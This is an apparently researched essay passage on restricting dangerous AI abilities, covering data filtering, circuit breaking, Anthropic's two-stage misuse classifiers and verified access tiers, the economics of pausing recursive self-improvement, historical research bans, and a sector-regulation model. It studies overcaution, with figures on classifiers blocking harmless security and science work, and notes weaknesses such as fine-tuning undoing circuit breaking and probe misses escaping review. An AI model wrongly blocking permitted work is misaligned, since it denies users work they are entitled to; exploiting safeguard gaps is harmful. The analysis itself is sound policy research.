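In O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, circuit breaking did slightly better than data filtering on multiple-choice questions about risky biology, and slightly worse when the models judged each answer separately. Neither did much harm to general abilities. But when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking soon wore off, while the filtered models still lacked the risky knowledge. Companies often train models on their own documents, so a hospital or a law firm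 could undo circuit breaking without meaning to.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also impairs a model's ability to use information about risky biology that it is given. When the researchers gave the models a passage containing the answer to a question on the subject, the filtered models could use it, while the circuit-broken ones did badly. This closes a gap in the protection, but it could also prevent an honest virologist from using the model to summarise a virology paper. Models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, and presumably have both sets of side effects.

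The researchers also tried to teach models false biology by training them on risky documents that another model had rewritten with errors. This showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores on risky biology often went up. The researchers suspect that even incorrect texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Blocking requests

A developer can leave the ability in the model and check how people use it. Anthropic does this with Opus 5 in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, with extra weight on long tasks because these tasks could do the most damage.

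Using two stages reduces computing costs. Suppose the probe costs almost nothing, because it uses activity the model already produces, and the separate language model costs half as much to run as the answer itself. Checking every request with the language model would add 50 per cent to the bill. If the probe passes on only 2 per cent of requests, the language model adds 1 per cent. This approach depends on a good probe, because the language model never checks the harmful requests that the probe misses.

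Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. In general, the share of blocked requests that are harmful is

ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of all requests that are harmful, t is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. In this example the result is just under 2 per cent, or about 53 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one.

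Wrong refusals can heavily burden the people whose work is closest to the forbidden use, even when the average refusal rate is low, because the mistakes will not fall evenly. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 5,000 requests in a million. Security workers send 10,000 of the million, and half of the wrong flags fall on them because their work looks most like an attack. They lose 2,500 requests, a quarter of their total, while everyone else loses about 0.25 per cent.

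A second check can remove many of the wrong flags. If it clears 95 per cent of the harmless requests that the first check flagged, and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the harmful ones, it lets through 4,750 harmless requests and about five harmful ones, leaving 250 harmless and about 90 harmful requests blocked. Anthropic saw a similar benefit with a classifier for nuclear topics. The classifier had flagged some harmless conversations about current events, and a second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

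Anthropic's tests show how much harmless work a strict filter can interrupt. FrontierBench consists of 74 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computational biology and graphics-chip programming. When Fable 5 attempted them, its safety classifiers flagged 42 per cent of its calls (individual requests to the model), and 26 per cent of its attempts had at least one flagged call. For Opus 5, the figures were 5 per cent of calls and 4 per cent of attempts. These counts cover all the safety classifiers, so some flags may have concerned biology rather than hacking.

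When the classifiers flagged a call in this test, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the attempt continued, so their effect on Fable 5's score can be estimated. Fable 5 scored 33.7 per cent overall and Opus 4.8 scored 18.7 per cent. If the flagged attempts were no harder than the others and went as well as Opus 4.8 would normally do, Fable 5 must have scored about 39 per cent on the rest (0.74 × 39 + 0.26 × 18.7 ≈ 33.7). The classifiers would then have lowered its overall score by about five points. The true loss could be smaller, because Fable 5 also did part of the work in the flagged attempts.

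The usual refusal statistics do not include harmless requests blocked by classifiers. In Anthropic's tests of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.35 per cent for Opus 4.8, but these figures count only refusals by the model itself. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model almost never refuses a harmless question while a separate filter interrupts much of its customers' technical work.

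Much of the improvement from Fable 5 to Opus 5 came from a change in the rule. Fable 5's classifiers blocked searches for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. Anthropic now lets all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws, but still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the form in which customers receive software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports that the company expected about 85 per cent fewer interventions than with Fable 5, close to the 88 per cent fall in flagged calls on FrontierBench.

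The new rule still blocks some legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants to check a medical device whose maker won't share the code. But it depends on a feature that a classifier can detect, unlike a user's intentions. On the activities that Anthropic still counts as harmful, the Opus 5 classifiers caught nearly as much as Fable 5's did.

They also held up fairly well against outside testers. One firm spent about 100 hours testing them and completed one forbidden task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Two others completed none. These results show only what those testers managed in the time they had.

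A classifier that passes blocked requests to another model also reduces the dangerous ability only to that model's level. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Each time the company upgrades the fallback model, blocked users get a more capable one.

### Giving verified users wider access

A classifier cannot distinguish attackers from legitimate security workers by their questions, so Anthropic also checks who is asking. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security workers access with fewer blocks. In October 2026, the company replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers, which cover Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet", so within three months of Opus 5 it was again offering more cyber ability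 in the Opus line.

| Level | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General access | No application needed | Users can review code, look for flaws in their own source code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts |
| Defense | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Proof of identity, a description of the work and a set of security controls |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Stricter security controls |
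| Specialized | Organisations only | The strictest controls, and an in-depth review together with the US government |

A "red team" attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weak points before criminals do. If users don't have approval, work such as analysing malicious software or confirming that an attack is possible may trigger the classifiers. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within seven business days. By default, it keeps records of how approved users work with the models so that it can watch for misuse. It can also narrow or withdraw their access.

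In the earlier example, the filter blocked 2,500 harmless requests from security workers. If four fifths of those came from people who could get verified, and verification lifted every block, 2,000 would go through. The total number of harmless requests blocked would fall from 5,000 to 3,000 without any improvement in the classifier. But the filter would no longer stop a criminal who passed the check or stole an approved user's account, which is why Anthropic attaches security requirements to each tier.

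The remaining 500 blocked requests would come from people who cannot qualify or do not apply. An independent researcher can get Defense access but not Red Team access. Approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, so a consultancy that wants to examine its clients' software needs separate permission. A start-up that wants to sell a flaw scanner built on the less restricted model cannot yet apply. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These rules suit large companies that defend their own systems better than small firms that defend other people's.

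### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Data filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on particular facts that few documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why their filter succeeded when other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic language had not reliably made models safer. A model can learn toxic language almost anywhere, but it will learn an unusual laboratory technique only from texts that describe it.

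Hacking seems to fall somewhere in between. Bug reports, software updates and programming manuals explain how programs fail, so a developer that deleted them from the training data would make its model worse at ordinary programming. The Opus 5 results suggest that finding flaws is hard to separate from programming, and that building complete attacks is easier to separate. But neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues filtered out material on hacking, so the claim that filtering would work badly there is inferred from how the finished models behave.

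The case for removal in biology also has limits. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model knows a fact, not whether it can guide someone through months of laboratory work. Anthropic, whose researchers found that filtering helped, still runs classifiers on biology requests to its leading models.

Removal is also likely to work better against known biological weapons than new ones. Anthropic distinguishes between a model that helps someone with basic training make a known weapon and one that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new one. Deleting documents could keep a known recipe from someone with basic training, but designing a new weapon takes general skill in biological research, which drug companies also pay for.

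## Where money and researchers go after a restriction

When a government bans a use of AI, developers still have the money, chips and engineers they would have devoted to it. If they move these to permitted uses, those uses may progress faster than they would have without the ban, even if the ban was expected to harm them.

### A laboratory's budget after a ban

Suppose a laboratory spends 100 a year, with 40 going to shared research, such as a base model that all its products use, and 20 to each of three uses. A government then bans one of the three, and the laboratory divides its remaining budget in the old proportions, with half for shared research and a quarter for each permitted use.

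| Yearly spending | Before the ban | Budget stays at 100 | Budget falls to 80 | Budget falls to 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research | 40 | 50 | 40 | 33.5 |
| Banned use | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the two permitted uses | 20 | 25 | 20 | 16.75 |
| Change in spending on everything left | | +25% | 0% | −16% |

The budget stays at 100 if the laboratory loses no income, perhaps because investors were paying for the banned use and will pay for something else instead. It falls to 67 if customers of the banned use supplied a third of the budget and now leave. The laboratory then saves 20 but loses 33, so funding for the other uses falls by 13.

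In general, if the laboratory spent s on the banned use alone and loses income of r, its spending on everything else changes by a factor of

(100 − r) / (100 − s)

The other uses lose funding only if the banned use brought in more money (r) than the laboratory spent on that use alone (s). A ban therefore hurts the other users most when the banned use was profitable and needed little work of its own.

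Popular commercial uses of a general-purpose model probably fit that description. In the earlier example, the loss of a fifth of Anthropic's revenue equalled 30 to 60 per cent of its spending on research computing. The company would have broken even only if it had been spending that much on work that helped just the banned use. A company that trains one model for all its customers is unlikely to spend so much on work that serves only a fifth of its business.

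The figures in the table also depend on the freed money being as useful in its new place as in the old one. If unbreakable contracts and departing staff use up half of the 20, the best case is a gain of 12.5 per cent. The laboratory could also abandon the old proportions and put all 20 into programming, which would double spending on programming and leave spending on medicine unchanged.

Unlike a commercial use, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not sold directly to customers. Banning it would remove a large cost and, at first, very little revenue, which should free money for other uses. But those uses would also lose the help of automated research, so they would gain overall only if the extra spending outweighed that loss, as in the earlier example of the 100 engineers.

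### The case for pausing only self-improvement

A supporter of a pause on RSI alone can use this reasoning to argue that the pause would speed up biology and most other sciences. On this view, only a small part of AI is very dangerous, namely AI that does AI research, designs chips, or writes the code needed for either. A government could pause that part and leave people free to use AI to prove theorems, predict protein shapes and write business software.

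Leading companies now put a lot of money and labour into practice tasks that teach models to do AI research and long programming projects. They could use the same resources to build tasks for biology or materials science. A pause might also make chips cheaper for everyone else, because without one, companies racing to improve their own models could outbid hospitals and universities for most of the available computing power.

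The argument's boldest claim is that if a company spent the whole budget of a leading model on biology, the result might be 10 to 100 times more capable in biology than a general model. That range is a guess, and the evidence on transfer suggests that the gain would depend on the subject. In the small-model experiments described earlier, mathematics improved with practice in any subject, so a developer would have gained little by concentrating on it, but a good deal by concentrating on puzzles. Biology could resemble either. AlphaFold succeeded at one well-defined problem for which scientists had already published many solved examples, and much of medicine has no comparable problems.

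Even if companies move their resources to biology, the benefit may not last, because without RSI the general models biologists use will improve more slowly. Suppose a ban raises yearly spending on biology by 25 per cent. Without the ban, spending stays the same, but automated research makes each year's work more productive than the last. The table uses invented numbers to show the total work done in each case, in units of one year's work at today's rate.

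| Total biology research by the end of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5.0 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| No ban, productivity grows 10% a year | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| No ban, productivity grows 50% a year | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 20.8 |

With 10 per cent growth, biology is ahead under the ban for five years, but with 50 per cent growth it loses that advantage by the end of the second year. METR's estimate for Anthropic, that AI accounted for most of a recent doubling in the pace of improvement, is closer to the 50 per cent case. But the estimate concerns well-specified tasks on a computer, and biologists also have to wait for cells to grow. Supporters of a narrow pause can accept that science would lose in the long run and still expect the loss to come late, because models' abilities are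 very uneven and depend heavily on what companies choose to train.

A narrow pause is harder to enforce than a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors can find a huge data centre, but to enforce a narrow pause they would have to check continuously which data and practice tasks go into every large run. Companies would contest borderline cases, for example by arguing that practice in machine-learning research makes a model better at biology. If officials accepted enough of these claims, the permitted model might be able to do AI research anyway.

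A narrow pause leaves AI companies with a profitable business, so they have less reason to defy it than they would a ban on everything they do. But they would also have a reason to cheat, since a company that secretly used recursive self-improvement could probably sell the best biology model.

Finally, the freed money may not last, because much of it comes from investors who expect the growth that RSI might bring. If they withdrew more than 20 of the 100 in the budget example, biology would have less money than before from the first year. Nobody can know in advance how investors would react, but earlier restrictions on research give some idea of how scientists and companies respond.

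### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Many Americans objected because the method destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on lines of these cells that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. He put no limits on private or state money.

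Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to measure what happened after the 2001 policy. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, reasoning that scientists cite the work they build on. They compared the counts for American and foreign papers before and after 2001. Because other countries were catching up with American science in general, they also made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which was also a new and exciting field in 1998 and which the policy did not affect.

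Relative to foreign work and to the RNA benchmark, American research was down 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer detectable.

American output had already fallen by half in 2001, although the announcement came in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Much of that first drop therefore probably came from uncertainty. The new administration had put grant applications on hold after the 2000 election while it reviewed the policy, and scientists did not know what it would allow. Companies that expect a ban on RSI but cannot tell what it will cover might hold back in the same way.

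The recovery depended on who could find other money or partners. Output recovered almost completely after 2003 at the 25 leading American universities, but only partly at other American institutions. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but not afterwards, so some Americans seem to have continued their work through partners in countries with looser rules. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

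There is less evidence that neighbouring fields gained. Scientists who gave up on human embryonic stem cells could easily have switched to adult or animal stem cells, and Furman and colleagues think many did. If large numbers had switched, American work on those other cells should have grown, and the shortfall in American embryonic research should look larger when measured against that work than against RNA interference. Instead it looks smaller, and is clear only in 2002 and 2003. The American share of papers on other stem cells also slipped from 2003. This is weak evidence against a large gain from displacement, and the method would miss scientists who left for unrelated fields.

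Compliance also took resources from permitted work. A scientist who wanted to use new cell lines had to keep them apart from anything federal grants paid for, which could mean a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells turn into brain cells, told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field. "Resources are taken away from other things," he said. An AI company that had to separate permitted research from forbidden research would face similar costs.

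The stem-cell policy withdrew one funder's money but left the research legal. A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would bind private companies, which pay for most leading AI research, so donors could not keep the research going. Foreign partners could, but only if they had enough chips and their governments had not agreed to the ban. The quick recovery of stem-cell research is therefore a fair guide to what would happen if a government only stopped funding automated AI research, but a poor guide to the effects of a well-enforced ban.

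### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor under such an order got no patent while it lasted and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. Officials issued more than 11,000 orders under a law of July 1940, or about one for every 25 applications. The orders covered inventions in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other fields. The office cancelled almost all of the orders at once in November 1945.

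Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied companies and other patent owners that had patents before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. He compared owners that had many of their wartime applications in a given technology ordered secret with owners that had few. The heavily affected owners were more likely to stop patenting in that technology, and the difference lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended.

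Small owners, those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, changed course much more than large ones. Owners with contracts from the government's wartime research office changed less than those without, probably because they still had a customer. Among small owners, and among owners that had worked in only one technology, those heavily affected were more likely to stop patenting altogether, so their effort did not simply move to another field. They may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks this less likely, because a shift to trade secrets should have shown up most in large companies.

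The secrecy orders also delayed work by other people. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 only for months. Gross therefore compared secret patents from different years, measuring each against ordinary patents from the same year and technology. Among owners without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The shortfall in citations appears among patents filed three or four years later, then fades. Gross concludes that the orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make anyone forget the original ideas.

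The secrecy orders may also have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. The catalogues included about a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy, but the 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of the terms from secret patents. The orders did achieve their purpose, since new technical terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books only after 1945.

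A secrecy order resembles a rule against releasing an AI model more than a ban on RSI, because inventors could continue their research. The law also forbade Americans to file for patents abroad without permission, whereas AI companies might be able to move restricted work abroad. Still, the results suggest that displacement helps permitted uses most when the restricted company already works on some of them. Google could move researchers from automated AI research to its medical models, but a start-up that sells only tools for automating AI research might have to close.

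A pause of a few years could change a small company's direction for much longer. Gross suggests that once companies had built up new skills and equipment, returning to their earlier work would have been expensive. But Congress made secrecy orders a permanent peacetime power in 1951, so inventors also had a continuing reason to avoid sensitive fields. An AI pause that ended without a continuing threat of restrictions might do less lasting damage.

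### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen to give it a new ability, such as infecting another species. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding some of this research. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause applied to projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. The pause bound every federal agency, but an agency's head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

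The pause quickly affected research that had a different purpose. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that some scientists received "cease-and-desist" letters from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Kanta Subbarao, an NIH biologist, said the moratorium had affected efforts to develop a small-animal model for MERS, a dangerous virus that had recently appeared in the Middle East. Scientists use such models to test drugs and vaccines before trying them on people. Making one may require adapting the virus to infect the animal, which can look very much like making it more dangerous to mammals.

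Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) show how common this overlap is in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*. They identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 describing research that made pathogens either stronger or weaker. Scientists make some vaccines by weakening a virus, and about 24 per cent of the papers concerned vaccine development. The two kinds of work use the same methods and often appear in the same study. Scientists also cannot always predict which result an experiment will produce. The 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus, so it would have affected only a small part of this research. Even so, Schuerger and colleagues expect any rule against the riskier work to restrict the safer work too.

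The evidence on where the researchers went is anecdotal. The NZ Herald describes a scientist named Sutton who had just finished bird-flu studies at the University of Maryland when the pause began. He told his wife it might be time to leave academic research, but he stayed and opened a laboratory at Penn State in 2017, the year the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. One career cannot show how many others left or how much work resumed. American researchers contributed to only about half of the papers that Schuerger and colleagues found, so teams abroad could have continued much of the stopped work.

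Like the stem-cell policy, the pause withdrew federal money and left private research legal, although GBH reports that the White House encouraged privately funded scientists to stop too. It is the closest of these cases to a ban on RSI in one important way, because its scope depended on what officials expected an experiment to produce. An engineer testing a new training method often cannot know whether it will help with one task or make the model better at everything, including AI research. A ban on every such test would stop a lot of ordinary work on models, but if it covered only the tests that engineers expected to improve AI research, some of the forbidden progress would happen by accident.

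### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In early April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Although the reason was privacy, the block applied to every use of ChatGPT, and economists saw a chance to measure how losing access affected programmers.

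*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The finding that attracted most attention was a 50 per cent fall in output over the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of a program, and the figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 per cent of these users published a release on an average day, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and releases were back to normal within days.

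The same economists have since replaced that estimate. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before and after the block. It found no significant effect on overall output. But Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other jobs to be done), with the fall concentrated among experienced users.

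Less experienced users seem to have done better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days without it, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them code with errors they could not easily spot, though it may simply have distracted them. This result is probably out of date, because models have become much better at programming since 2023 and losing them would now hinder a beginner far more.

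In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) examined a longer period and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the four weeks of the block. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' productivity by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When access returned, the Italians reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6 per cent more. In this study, productivity depended on ChatGPT most among beginners.

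The longer study is the better guide to the losses from a lasting ban, because most programming projects take longer than the four days the shorter study covered. The shorter study may still be right that some beginners worked better for a few days. Neither study covers private code, where companies do much of their paid work.

Many Italians also tried to get around the block. Italian search interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index on the first working day, and by about 21 points on average over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also estimate that the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent. They could not observe how many people reached ChatGPT with these tools. If many did, the measured losses understate the effect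 of cutting off access completely. Programmers could also legally use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that the block did not cover.

So demand shifted to unofficial access or to other AI products, and little of it left AI. The block also lasted only a month in one country, so it probably didn't change OpenAI's research budget or the quality of its next model. We can learn from it about the immediate harm to users of losing a tool, but very little about the slower effects of a ban on developing better ones.

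Evading a ban on development would also be harder. A VPN can connect a programmer to a model on a foreign server, but there would be no model to reach if every country with enough chips stopped the training. If only one country stopped it, its programmers could turn to foreign models, and their subscriptions would help pay for the research their government had banned.

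## When economic models favour restrictions by sector

A government worried about AI could keep it out of some sectors for years and let others use it immediately. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model when this would make sense and find a good case for restricting the most dangerous sectors longest. But in their model, keeping a technology out of one sector never slows its progress in another, so the case looks stronger than it would if the model included spillovers.

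### When a sector should switch

Every sector starts with an old technology, O, and can switch to a new one, N. Their qualities, Q_O and Q_N, grow at rates g_O and g_N, with g_N greater than g_O. A sector produces Q_O with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits the work.

The new technology may also lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. After a disaster, any sector i that still uses the technology does damage of δᵢQ_N a year. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly study the case where δᵢ is at least as large as α, so every sector would want to go back to the old technology. Each sector has a probability η of being unable to switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

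Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. Each quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all, so society learns about the danger simply by waiting. A sector should switch once its yearly gain is larger than its expected yearly loss:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δᵢ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, so μλη is the chance per year that it arrives and traps the sector. The brackets contain society's loss from a trapped sector, which is the old technology's forgone output plus the amount by which the sector's damage exceeds its new output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g into its value today, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

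Solving for δᵢ gives a damage threshold, L. If k stands for Q_O/Q_N, then

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − k)/(μλη) − k/(ρ − g_O)]

Sectors whose δᵢ is below the threshold L should use the new technology, and the rest should wait. L rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one and as a disaster seems less likely, so the safest sectors adopt it first and the most dangerous last.

### A timetable from the model

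In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the two technologies start out equally good and α is 1. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the new one by 2.6 per cent, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average (λ = 0.05) and traps half of the sectors that use the technology (η = 0.5). Across sectors, δᵢ is spread evenly from 1 to 5.

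After 30 quiet years, μ has fallen to 5.3 per cent and k to 0.8353, so

L = 1 + 0.014 × [0.1647/0.001321 − 0.8353/0.02] = 2.16

On a damage scale of 1 to 5, the share of sectors with damages between 1 and 2.16 is 1.16/4, or 29 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other years and for a new technology that grows by 3.8 per cent, the example's other growth rate.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of sectors using the technology, g_N = 2.6% | Best share, g_N = 3.8% |
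|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

With the slower-growing technology, no sector should start before about year 18, and a sector whose damages are twice its output should wait about 29 years. These are model results, not forecasts about AI, and they depend heavily on the initial 20 per cent chance of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman chose that figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. With 10 per cent instead, the best share after 30 years would be 81 per cent, and the wait of 29 years would fall to 20. Businesses have taken up AI far sooner than this timetable allows. The model is more useful for deciding which sectors should wait longest than for setting dates.

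### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

From about year 22, the faster-growing technology should be used in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one. It offers more to everyone who adopts it, but the damage it does also grows faster in a sector that cannot give it up.

A sector with δᵢ = 2 in year 30 should switch if growth is 2.6 per cent, because the yearly gain is 16 per cent of the sector's new output and the expected loss is 15 per cent. If growth is 3.8 per cent, it should not switch yet, because the gain is 42 per cent but the expected loss is 70 per cent. The expected loss rises sharply because permanent damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount (1/0.014), compared with 500 times (1/0.002) at 3.8 per cent. A few years' delay also matters less when most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future.

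This result concerns how soon to use a technology and does not imply that slower technical progress would be better. A society that waits can still enjoy the better technology later. The result therefore gives little direct support to a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which would reduce g_N itself, not just keep the technology out of a sector.

The result also requires damages to be large and to grow with the technology's quality. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that in sectors where damages are smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. In the *Online Appendix*, they find the same when damages stay constant as the technology improves. They think AI's dangers mostly grow with its abilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a better model finds more flaws. It is less obvious for police face recognition, because a system that already identifies nearly everyone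 may not threaten privacy much more when it improves.

### Taxes and sandboxes

Companies will tend to switch too early, because they bear only part of the harm they might do. If the companies in sector i bear damages of γᵢQ_N, they start using the technology when γᵢ falls below L, although society would prefer them to wait until δᵢ does. A government can correct this with a yearly tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector:

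τᵢ = μληᵢ × (δᵢ − γᵢ)/(ρ − g_N) × Q_N

The tax equals the expected harm that the companies ignore. It is higher where companies ignore more of the harm and where a sector is more likely to get stuck. In the example with 2.6 per cent growth, companies with δᵢ = 4 and γᵢ = 2 would start using the technology in year 29 if the government left them alone. A tax of about 20 per cent of their output would stop them that year. The tax would fall to about 12 per cent by year 40, when they should start. In the long run it disappears only if λ is greater than g_N, which means that confidence in the technology grows faster than the damage it could do.

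Setting a separate tax for every sector takes a great deal of information. A uniform tax is enough if the sectors that could do the most damage to society are also those whose companies would suffer most from that damage. The government then sets the tax at each date to suit the sector that is about to switch to the new technology. But a uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors switch, because the companies with the least to lose always go first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

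These three invented sectors show the problem, using the same growth rates and risks as before:

| Sector | Damage to society, δᵢ | Damage that companies bear, γᵢ | Year companies start without regulation | Best year to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scans | 2 | 1.2 | 21 | 29 |
| Accounting | 3 | 1.5 | 24 | 35 |
| Social media | 4 | 1.0 | 18 | 40 |

Any uniform tax that keeps social media companies out until year 40 also keeps out hospitals and accountants. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with damages below a chosen level may use the technology at any time and the others must wait until a set date. A sandbox that makes only sectors with damages above 3.5 wait until year 40 gets the date right for social media, but hospitals and accountants still start too early, in years 21 and 24.

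Combining a tax with a sandbox gives all three sectors the right starting date. The sandbox holds back social media, and a uniform tax, adjusted over time, delays medical scans to year 29 and accounting to year 35. Acemoglu and Lensman state, but do not prove, that the combination is generally better than either policy alone. A sandbox can change the order in which sectors start, which a tax cannot do, but it sets only one date, so a tax is needed to give every sector a different one.

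In the model, some sandbox is provably better than no regulation if companies in every sector ignore part of the harm. When a dangerous sector is about to adopt the technology, its companies think the gain barely covers their own risk. The risk to everyone is greater, so a short delay does more good than harm. A long delay may not do more good than harm, because the technology may become safe enough for the sector to use before the delay ends.

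Governments more often use "sandbox" to mean supervised testing before release, as do Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They find that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. They recommend that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm needs testing, then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Their approach restricts one product at a time, so it would not keep a safe product out of a dangerous sector.

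### What the model leaves out

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology grows at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does, so a ban loses only what the banned sector would have gained. This assumption leaves out innovational complementarity, the link through which users' demand funds better technology, and so the model understates the losses from sector bans.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are four equally large sectors in year 30 of the slower-growth timetable. Three low-damage sectors already use the technology, and the fourth, with δᵢ = 4, wants to start. Keeping it out for a year gives up a gain of 16.5 per cent of one sector's output and avoids an expected loss of 34 per cent, so the ban is clearly worthwhile. But if the lost demand also makes the technology 5 per cent worse, the other three sectors lose 5 per cent each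 and the total loss from the ban rises to 31.5 per cent. If the technology becomes 6 per cent worse, the ban gives up more than it saves. (This calculation ignores that worse technology would also do slightly less damage in a disaster.) In the earlier invented example of a producer and three uses, banning one use lowered quality by between 4 and 33 per cent, so whether a ban is worthwhile would depend on how strongly AI developers respond to demand.

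The model also adds up the output of all sectors, so a sector that stands still does not hold back the others. Real sectors often need each other. Better drug design is of little use to patients if clinical trials remain slow. Suppose two sectors start at 1, and one rises to 10 while a ban holds the other at 1. A simple average gives total output of 5.5. If the sectors are complements and output is their harmonic mean, it is

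2/(1/1 + 1/10) = 1.8

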